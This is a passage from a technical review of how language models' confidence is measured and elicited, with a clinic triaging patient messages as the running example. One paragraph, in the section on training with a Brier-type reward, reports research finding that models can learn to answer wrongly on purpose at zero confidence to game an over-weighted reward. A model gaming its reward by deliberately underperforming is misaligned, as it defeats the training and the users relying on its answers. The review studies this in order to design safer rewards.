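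C@*r* is calculated using the best threshold for the test data, chosen after the outcomes are known. A clinic has to set its threshold on earlier cases, so it should expect somewhat lower coverage or somewhat higher risk than in the test. When the risk limit is strict, C@*r* can also depend heavily on a few confident errors.

### What a given AUROC costs

The simulation by Yona and colleagues relates AUROC to the share of right answers that must be withheld to reduce errors. As the previous section reported, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of .71 and about 28% at .85. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about .95.

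For 1,000 messages, of which the model would answer 750 correctly, the figures work out as follows:

| AUROC | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Messages for the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| .71 | 360 | 19 | 621 |
| .85 | 540 | 28 | 432 |

At .71, the clinician reads well over half of the messages, including 390 that the model would have got right. Most published results are in this range. Yona and colleagues cite an average of .79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, a best result of .79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and .68 to .72 for GPT-4o-mini on writing biographies. These are older models, but Yona and colleagues knew of no method that came near .95 on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

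The share of right answers withheld depends on more than AUROC, however, because ROC curves with the same area can have different shapes. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, a common textbook assumption, reaching the same 5% error rate would mean withholding about 94% of the right answers at an AUROC of .71 and about 46% at .85. The figure of 52% is close to the best case. As long as answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be right, any score with an AUROC of .71 requires withholding at least 50%. Finding the share for a particular model requires plotting that model's own curve.

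### Better answers or better confidence

Selective accuracy AUC rises when a model ranks its answers better or answers more questions correctly. A model with 90% accuracy that ranked its answers at random would have a selective accuracy AUC of .90, higher than the .884 of the comparison-based order, which ranks well but starts from an accuracy of 70%. Excess AURC removes only part of the effect of accuracy. A random ranking by a model with 95% accuracy has an excess AURC of about .05, the same as the comparison-based order.

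*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. Llama 3 Base had an AUROC of .85 and Gemma 2 had .76. But after each model withheld the half of its answers with the lowest scores, 80% of Gemma 2's remaining answers were correct, compared with 74% of Llama 3 Base's, because Gemma 2 had started 15 points ahead. Abstaining raised Llama 3 Base's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma 2's by 17.

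If two elicitation formats each produce their own answers, a difference in AURC could come from the accuracy of the answers or from how well the confidence ranks them. Applying both formats to the same answers avoids this confound, which matters when an experiment is about the confidence itself. Someone choosing a complete system can ignore the source of the difference and choose the system with better selective accuracy.

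Calibration measures have a similar problem. If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, although their confidence is equally uninformative. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often accuracy decides such comparisons. They compared eight pairs of models or settings on five sets of questions, using stated scores, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. They then repeated each comparison in three ways that control for accuracy. The first kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The second reweighted one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's accuracy. In the third, both models judged the same pool of answers.

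The better-calibrated model changed in 265 of 720 comparisons, and 122 of these reversals held in at least 95% of resamples of the questions. These are results for stated confidence on FreshQA, a set of factual questions:

| Models compared | Accuracy | ECE, all questions | ECE, questions with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B / 72B | 21% / 39% | .533 / .423 | .546 / .561 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / 70B | 32% / 49% | .507 / .329 | .466 / .505 |
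| Qwen3 8B without / with reasoning | 27% / 36% | .607 / .464 | .617 / .653 |
| GPT-OSS 20B / 120B | 40% / 48% | .478 / .372 | .511 / .383 |

In the first three rows, the more accurate model loses its advantage and falls slightly behind. The larger GPT-OSS model keeps its lead here but loses it when both models judge the same pool of answers.

The reversals show that a lower ECE is weak evidence of better confidence when the models differ in accuracy, but they don't show that the smaller models are better calibrated. Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of .9 and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer .6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE from 0 to .3, even though its original probabilities were correct. Dropping questions based on whether the model answered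 them correctly also distorts accuracy.

Yang and colleagues did not apply their method to AUROC or AURC, and they leave selective prediction to future work. Reweighting would not change AUROC, because AUROC only compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. That is a good reason to prefer it for comparing models, and Rabanser and Papernot cite two research groups that recommend it for this reason. But accuracy can still affect AUROC indirectly, an effect psychologists have studied for decades.

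### Signal detection and the M-ratio

Signal detection theory describes decisions between two options, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. It assumes that each review produces some amount of internal evidence. The evidence from positive reviews follows one normal curve and the evidence from negative reviews another, with the same width. The decider answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

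*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the decider calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The formula separates sensitivity from bias, so a decider that guesses has a *d′* of 0 whether it mostly guesses "positive" or "negative".

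The decision about the review is a type-1 decision. Judging whether that decision was right is a type-2 decision, and the same formula works for it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. A "yes" is a hit if the model had answered the question correctly and a false alarm if it had answered wrongly.

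| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" or "no" matched the outcome | Type-2 *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini has the most matches but the lowest *d′*. It claimed to know the answer to about 88% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 53% for Claude. All three models would have had more matches if they had always said "yes". The raw match rate mostly measures how often a model is right and how often it claims to know the answer.

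Type-2 *d′* removes the bias toward "yes", but neither it nor AUROC adjusts for task difficulty. In signal detection theory, confidence and the decision come from the same evidence, so weak evidence limits both. The further the evidence lies from the criterion, the surer the decider should be. An unbiased decider with a *d′* of 1 is right 69% of the time, and its confidence can reach an AUROC of at most about .66, even if it uses its evidence perfectly. With a *d′* of 3, it is right 93% of the time and can reach about .90. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect an easier task rather than better self-knowledge.

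Meta-*d′*, which corrects for this, is the *d′* that an ideal decider would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-*d′* divided by the actual *d′*. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the decision, and 0.5 means they are only as informative as those of an ideal decider with half the *d′*. The ratio can exceed 1 if the decider gains further evidence between answering and rating.

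Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, computed it for three language models on tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each result is based on 10,000 sentences, or 20,000 for the first task.

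| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | *d′* | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | .86 | .69 | .90 |
| | AUROC | .87 | .80 | .85 |
| Speech or writing | *d′* | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | .87 | .65 | .77 |
| | AUROC | .73 | .63 | .67 |
| Missing "the" | *d′* | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | .83 | .71 | .69 |
| | AUROC | .77 | .57 | .55 |

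DeepSeek's AUROC falls from .80 on the first task to .57 on the last, while its M-ratio hardly changes. By the M-ratio, its confidence reflected about the same fraction of the available evidence on each task, but less evidence was available on the last. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (.80 against .67) but a lower M-ratio (.69 against .77).

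AUROC is more useful than the M-ratio for deciding what to hand over, because a clinician has to deal with the errors that get through, whatever their cause. The M-ratio helps identify where to look for improvement. If the M-ratio is near 1 and AUROC is poor, asking for confidence in a better way will gain little, and the model needs better evidence. A low M-ratio suggests that the model has information about its errors that its ratings leave out, which a different format might reveal.

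The M-ratio requires normal distributions with equal variance and a real choice between two options. Servajean and Servajean cite recent work that questions whether it is independent of task performance and of a general tendency to give high or low ratings. The number of steps on the rating scale can also change it.

The M-ratio assumes a choice between two options, which open-ended questions don't offer. In an earlier version of his study, Cacioli computed M-ratios for such questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but he later withdrew them. Because there was no separate two-way decision, *d′* and meta-*d′* both came from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models had a rank correlation of .95 with the unequal widths of their confidence curves.

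Cacioli now uses a measure that needs no such assumptions. It divides the information that confidence provides about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness, so it is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when confidence fully determines correctness. On the trivia questions, it ranged from .15 for Gemma 2 to .30 for Llama 3 Base. The four models ranked in the same order on this measure as on their gains from withholding half of their answers, a match that would occur by chance once in 24 tries. AUROC also gave the same order, so the new measure added nothing to the ranking.

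A further revision in July 2026 fixed a more basic problem: the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. The earlier finding that more accurate models have less informative confidence no longer held. Every measure in this section depends on answers being correctly labeled "right" or "wrong", so grading errors that vary with a model's style can reverse a comparison.

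### A score based on decisions

All the ranking measures ignore the level of the scores, but a user who acts on a "99%" needs that number to be right. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which depends on both the level and the order of the scores.

It starts from a user with a risk threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer is worth 1 to this user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = .5 an error cancels one right answer, and at *t* = .9 it cancels nine. The user's best policy is to accept an answer when its chance of being right is at least *t*. Not knowing that chance, the user accepts it when the stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. BAS is the average value over all thresholds and all answers, and each answer contributes

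- *s*, if it is right
- *s* + ln(1 − *s*), if it is wrong

At a stated confidence of .99, a right answer adds .99 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 3.62. If the stated confidence is *s* and the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected contribution is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its slope, 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), is zero exactly when *s* = *p*, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

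For the ten answers, BAS is .26 with the stated scores and .39 with the rescaled scores from the previous section, although both sets of scores have the same AUROC. Giving every answer a confidence of .70 yields a BAS of .34. Calculating BAS for the comparison-based order requires converting the order into probabilities first.

The Brier score can be derived from decisions in almost the same way as BAS, although Wu and colleagues describe BAS as the only common measure with such a derivation. If a right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*, averaging the score over all thresholds *t* gives the Brier score, apart from a change of scale and a term that depends only on accuracy. BAS divides both values by 1 − *t*, which gives much more weight to users with the strictest thresholds, so the choice between the two measures depends on which users matter most. Wu and colleagues also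 offer versions of BAS that give strict thresholds still more weight.

In the study, twelve models each gave an answer and a confidence score in one reply. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same scores on the usual measures, ECE (.68 and .69) and AURC (.75 and .74). But Llama 3.3 had a BAS of −2.97 and Mistral Medium −1.26, because Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. All twelve models had a negative BAS on these questions. Refusing every question gives a BAS of 0, so the average user would have done better to ignore the models than to trust their stated confidence. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all twelve had a positive BAS, from .39 to .76.

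A correction learned from 1,000 other questions raised Llama 3.3's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to .02. This removes nearly all the harm, but the model is still hardly more useful than one that never answers, because it gets only about one question in five right and its confidence scores do little to identify which answers are correct. For models that often claim to be completely certain, the size of a negative BAS also depends partly on a cap on confidence. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at .9999 because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% scores −8.2. With a cap of .999, it would score −5.9.

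### What each measure ignores

In the table, the set of graded answers is fixed. "Accuracy" refers to whether a model can improve its result just by answering more questions correctly.

| Measure | Level of the scores | Order | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Ignored |
| AUROC | Ignored | Counts, every mixed pair equally | No direct effect, but easier tasks allow higher values | Count half |
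| AURC and selective accuracy AUC | Ignored | Counts, most of all near the top | Counts heavily | Depend on the tie-break |
| Excess AURC | Ignored | Counts, most of all near the top | Partly removed | Depend on the tie-break |
| AUGRC | Ignored | Counts, as in AUROC | Counts | Count half |
| Coverage at a fixed risk | Ignored | Counts only for which answers clear the threshold | Counts | Tied answers pass or fail together |
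| M-ratio | Ignored, in principle | Counts | Removed, in principle | Allowed for as steps of the rating scale |
| BAS | Counts, above all for confident errors | Counts only through the levels | Counts | No separate penalty |

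## Absolute elicitation by numbers and words

Absolute elicitation works on a single case, with nothing to compare it to. If one message reaches the clinic at night, the model can answer it and state a confidence of .90 in the same call. The clinic can also check that number against its records. About 180 of 200 answers with that score should be right. If only 150 are, the clinic knows that a score of .90 from this model means about a .75 chance of being right. A comparison such as "surer about the booster than the rash" can't be checked this way because it doesn't include a probability for either answer.

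Early results on how far to trust such scores were mixed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes judge their own answers through P(True), the probability they assign to the token "True". In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that in models trained on human feedback, stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities. That year, Xiong and colleagues found that stated numbers were systematically too high, perhaps because models imitate how people express confidence. They also found that no way of asking worked best everywhere.

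### A number with the answer or in a second call

In the version that takes the least compute, the model gives an answer followed by an integer from 0 to 100, where 0 means no confidence and 100 means certainty. In the two-call version, the model receives the question and its answer in a second prompt and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This takes more compute, but the model can judge a finished answer, and a researcher can reword the confidence question without changing the answer.

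Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these versions on the same 99 trivia questions. They also sampled three more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the first.

| Source of the score | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC / ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | .956 / .029 | .937 / .048 |
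| Number in a second call | .920 / .133 | .959 / .075 |
| Agreement with three more samples | .765 / .064 | .790 / .144 |
| Average of first number and agreement | .973 / .032 | .926 / .075 |

The second call slightly improved the confidence ranking of Sonnet's answers and slightly worsened that of DeepSeek's. It also made DeepSeek underconfident, with an average confidence of .78 when 91% of its answers were right. But the models made only nine and eight errors, and moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by more than .1, so the differences between the first two rows are too small to mean much. The gap between stated numbers and agreement is larger and appears in both models.

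Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and changed the question. One new prompt asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. A coherent forecaster would get the same score either way. DeepSeek's scores changed by .043 on average and Sonnet's by .066, moving 4% and 6% of the answers across a threshold of .8. But an ordinary paraphrase changed the scores about as much, by .084 and .053, so asking for the probability of error seems to have no special effect. A threshold applies only to the wording it was set for, so a clinic that edits its prompt should set the threshold again.

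### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

When a second call asks a model for its confidence, the conversation usually shows the answer as something the model said earlier. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this affects the model's confidence. They placed each of the four options from MMLU multiple-choice questions either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message, then asked six open-weight models for their confidence in that option.

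Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when an option was presented as the model's own answer rather than the user's. The confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. Depending on the method of asking, the total ranged from 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own and from 135% to 243% for those presented as the user's. GPT-5.2 also gave percentages 11 points higher for answers presented as its own.

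The model would not have chosen most of the "own" answers on these questions, so the test measures the effect of the answer's role in the conversation. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, but was often smaller. One remedy that requires no extra resources is to present the answer as if the user had written it. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of stated percentages by .18 on average. It is unclear whether it also improves the ranking of answers by confidence, because the main comparisons measure only the level of confidence and its calibration.

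### Words in place of numbers

Verbal categories replace the number with a label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so that "high" became .83. The ECE depends partly on the values chosen. A prompt can avoid this problem by giving a range beside each label, such as "Likely" (0.6–0.7). Any increasing conversion preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, but a short list of labels produces many ties.

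Labels did not make the models more cautious. Presenting an answer as the model's own had the largest effect with labels, 27 points on average, compared with 18 for percentages and 16 for P(True).

### The probability of "True"

Researchers can calculate P(True) from the probabilities of the model's two possible replies:

P(True) = *p*("True") / (*p*("True") + *p*("False"))

P(True) gives a continuous score, so ties are rare, but it requires access to token probabilities. Its calibration also depends on how the model was trained. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of .04 with P(True) before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned model had an ECE of .32 in its usual chat format.

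Even so, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages in all six tuned models. Tian and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite finding, but they compared stated numbers with the probability of the answer itself, not with P(True). The MMLU test also had models judge every option, three quarters of which were wrong, so habitually answering "90%" raised ECE far more than it would have if the models had judged only their preferred answers.

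P(True) did badly in a test on long texts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, had gpt-oss-120b write biographies, split them into single claims, and compared ways of scoring each claim. Stated confidence had an AUROC of .74, and the best score based on token probabilities had .69. P(True) had .35, so it ranked wrong claims above right ones more often than not. Reversing its ranking would have given .65.

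The model wrote one to three sentences of reasoning before stating each score, and it saw all the claims from a biography in one prompt, so it could compare them as it went. The result therefore isn't a pure test of absolute elicitation, and it covers only one model and one set of biographies. It still suggests that a stated score can be the better choice when a long answer mixes safe and doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues use the scores to make doubtful claims vaguer, for example by replacing an exact date of birth with the year, which gives the system an option between answering and withholding.

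### Agreement combined with stated scores

Self-consistency scores an answer by how often further samples agree with it, instead of by the model's stated confidence. If a model answers "eczema" with a stated confidence of .90, and three further samples give eczema, eczema and ringworm, the agreement is 2/3. Meyer and colleagues tested averaging the agreement with the stated confidence, which gives .78 in this example. Another version weights each sample's vote by its stated confidence.

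In their experiment, averaging improved DeepSeek's AUROC and lowered Sonnet's, but neither change was statistically reliable. Agreement was the weakest signal, partly because three samples allow only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), which leaves many ties. More samples would reduce the ties but would help less with repeated mistakes, because a model that has learned something false will usually repeat it. All three extra samples repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

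### Clustering on round numbers

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 values, but models use few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an answer and a confidence score in one reply. The roughly 3,100 questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Most common value | Three most common | Distinct values | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy | AUROC |
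|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 1.42 | 81% | .88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 1.88 | 76% | .84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 1.12 | 79% | .82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 1.71 | 72% | .80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | .95 | 78% | .79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 1.01 | 68% | .74 |

Entropy measures how varied the replies are. It would be 1 bit if the replies were split equally between two values, and 6.66 bits if they were split equally among all 101.

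The scores the models give most often are also too high. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it scored 95. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it scored 100, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%, so a score of 100 from Gemini gives almost no information about which of its answers are right.

These figures can't all be correct. If Gemini gave its most common value 68% of the time and its three most common 92% of the time, its entropy must be more than 1.1 bits, not .95. Its reported AUROC of .79 is further off. By the reported shares, about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones are tied at 100, so its AUROC could not be much above .6 even if it had ranked all its other answers perfectly. The .74 for Qwen3 30B is also too high, by a smaller margin.

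The other models' AUROCs are possible despite the heavy clustering, because the few low scores could fall mostly on wrong answers. The questions are also fairly easy for the models, and easier questions allow a higher AUROC, so the range of .74 to .88 may not be typical of stated confidence on hard questions.

Ghosh and colleagues and Rodriguez and Rohrbach also found similar clustering in other models. It persisted through most of the changes Dai and Wang made to the scale. With a range of 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of replies were still multiples of five. With a range of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside it. When 60 meant "no confidence", the models still gave scores near the top, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from .08 to .16. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes replies more random, 88% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five.

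### Whether a 0–20 scale is better

The practical advice from Dai and Wang's study is to ask for a score from 0 to 20. They added a seventh model and compared scales ending at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, and the advantage over 0–100 was significant for all seven on the study's main measure, the M-ratio.

Dai and Wang's M-ratio can't correct for the difficulty of the task. An M-ratio should divide how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (meta-*d′*) by how well the model performs the task (*d′*), but Dai and Wang calculate both from confidence. For each, the hit rate is the share of right answers with confidence above a cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above a cutoff. The ratio therefore compares two cutoffs on one score, much like the ratios that Cacioli withdrew. Dividing their meta-*d′* by their M-ratio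 gives a *d′* of 1.9 to 2.0 for all six main models, although accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%, so their M-ratio is little more than meta-*d′* divided by two.

The measure Dai and Wang call meta-*d′* is actually the type-2 *d′* at one cutoff. It still measures discrimination, and its average over the seven models rose from 1.51 on the 0–100 scale to 1.59 on the 0–20 scale. But some of that gain could come from the cutoff, which falls differently on each scale. The ratings above .9 are only 10 on a scale to 10, 19 and 20 on a scale to 20, and 91 to 100 on a scale to 100. An AUROC for each scale would show whether discrimination improved, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100.

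Other evidence does favor the shorter scale. ECE was lower by .02 to .04 in each of the six main models. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's scores that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%, although such values make up about a fifth of either scale. Asking for 0 to 20 adds no overhead and seems worth trying, though the expected gain is modest.

### Stated confidence and the model's choice to abstain

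Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence, using 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. The models first answered without being able to abstain. The researchers recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option and, in a second call, asked the model to rate its confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later, the models answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

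In all four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), the confidence labels and the token probabilities both predicted which questions the model would decline. Each added information that the other lacked, and the two correlated at only about .3 to .4. The labels were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither signal did this well in Gemma, whose token-based confidence had an AUROC of .62.

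To test for causation, the researchers altered Gemma's activations along a direction that distinguished its confident answers from its unconfident ones. Pushing toward low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and pushing toward high confidence lowered it to 7%. Changes in the confidence the model assigned to its options accounted for most of this effect.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models can detect errors using information missing from their answer probabilities. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because predicting when a model will abstain differs from predicting when it will be wrong. A model that relies on its less accurate signal may abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, abstaining removed about 337 right answers and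 229 wrong ones. Treated as a confidence score with two values, its choice to answer or abstain has an AUROC of about .55.

Models also did not apply the threshold they were told to use. The researchers instructed them to answer only if they were more than *T*% sure, and varied *T*. GPT-4o abstained more as *T* rose, but it was far too cautious. When *T* was 46, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 80%. By the same fitted formula, with *T* at 80 it would need a confidence of about 99% to be as likely to answer as to abstain. The first version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases. A clinic avoids this problem by collecting the score and applying the threshold itself.

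### Training with a Brier-type reward

The methods so far take the model as it is. Reinforcement learning can change it, by having the model answer many questions and making the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed RLCR, which rewards the right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence:

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. At *c* = .9, a right answer earns .99 and a wrong one earns −.81. The reward is pointwise, meaning it depends on one answer at a time.

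If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. With *p* = .6, stating .6 scores .36 on average and stating .9 scores .27. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also raises its average score by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

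Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this second property depends on the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty counts double. If a model with a 30% chance of being right answers honestly, its expected reward is .3 − 2 × .21 = −.12, but it can get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. The reward is safe from this strategy only if the weight is at most 1. They found that such deliberate errors can arise in training on ordinary sets of questions. They also show that if the model may report only certain confidence values, such as whole percentages, a safe reward leads it to a permitted value next to the true probability.

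Training can stop well short of this optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* attributes this to confidence scores being clustered before training starts. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below .5, and the scores were also high on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores the model gives, so the push toward or away from a score is proportional to how often the model gives it. A model that almost never gives .30 therefore has almost no chance to learn when .30 is right.

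After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B still gave mostly high confidence scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples with a wide range of scores. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and set the target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of the particular response. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of .8 and its wrong ones .3. The average target is still .6. The training set contains equally many responses for each target, and the model learns its reasoning only from the right ones. RLCR can follow as before. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of the training, and eight of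 other questions:

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC / ECE | Other questions: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | .72 / .34 | .66 / .47 |
| Reward for right answers only | .73 / .32 | .64 / .52 |
| RLCR | .82 / .14 | .69 / .31 |
| CalibSFT | .80 / .14 | .61 / .25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | .86 / .09 | .71 / .18 |

RLCR clearly helps, but the study also reports that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from .72 to .82 in the table. Outside mathematics, the ranking of answers by confidence improves much less. ECE falls by about as much as it does in mathematics, but it starts higher and is still .18 in the best version. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on these other questions but made the ranking worse, so a clinic that used it would get more believable confidence numbers but would choose less well which messages to defer.

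The same experiments give better evidence on how fine a scale needs to be, because they compare AUROC directly. With both stages of training, AUROC on mathematics was .80 when the model could choose only "low", "medium" or "high", .84 with integers from 0 to 9, and .86 with 21 values, with almost no further gain from using 101.

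## Rating and comparing in human perception and confidence

People can often tell which of two tones is higher even when they cannot name the pitch of either. Psychologists have studied this difference between comparing and rating since the 1920s. Their work suggests that a language model might compare its answers better than it scores them, but also shows when comparing has no advantage.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

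A teacher who looks at the same handwriting specimen on two occasions will probably get a slightly better impression on one of them. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, built a method of measurement on this inconsistency. He described the impressions that a specimen makes by a normal curve. Its center *S* is the specimen's value, and its standard deviation σ measures how much the impressions vary. When the teacher compares two specimens, she prefers whichever makes the better impression at that moment. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the share of times she prefers specimen 1 reveals how far apart the two values are:

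*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

Here *x*₁₂ is the position of that share on the normal curve (the function *z* in the formula for *d′*), and *r* is the correlation between momentary fluctuations in the two impressions. In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, *r* is zero and both specimens have the same σ, which is the unit of measurement. The formula then becomes *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.414 × *x*₁₂, so a specimen that the teacher prefers 76% of the time is one unit better than the other.

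The distances depend on the teacher's inconsistency. If she prefers specimen 1 every time, *x*₁₂ is infinite, and the comparisons show which specimen is better but not by how much. The zero point is also arbitrary. Thurstone set one specimen's value to zero and measured the others relative to it, so a set of excellent specimens and a set of poor ones can have identical values.

Thurstone gave two reasons why *r* might not be zero. A teacher in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than they would otherwise seem, which makes *r* positive and the comparison less noisy. An unusually fine specimen can also make the one beside it look worse. This effect, called contrast, makes *r* negative and the comparison noisier. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and stronger for simple ones such as weights and shades of gray.

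### How many levels people can identify

Rating means placing a single item on a scale, and people can do this reliably for only a few levels. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments in which people identified items presented one at a time. In one, by Pollack, listeners assigned numbers to tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. They never confused the tones when there were two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more. Their replies carried at most about 2.5 bits of information however many tones Pollack used, enough to identify one of six tones without error. Across all the experiments with items that varied in a single respect, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels, with a range of 3 to 15 levels.

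Neither spreading the tones further apart nor using a finer response scale helped much. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could reply with any number from 0 to 100, and others could use only the positions that occurred. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. Language models also leave most of a 0–100 scale unused, though the cause may differ.

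People's poor performance at identification is puzzling because they can easily tell neighboring tones apart when they hear only those two. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people have no lasting scale in memory. In their model, every rating is implicitly a comparison with a recent item. A listener judges how much the current tone differs from the previous one, then chooses a reply using that difference and the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just revealed.

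This would explain why replies lean toward the previous item and, more weakly, away from items further back. It also fits an experiment by Luce and colleagues (1982), in which listeners distinguished neighboring loudness levels better when each tone was close in loudness to the one before.

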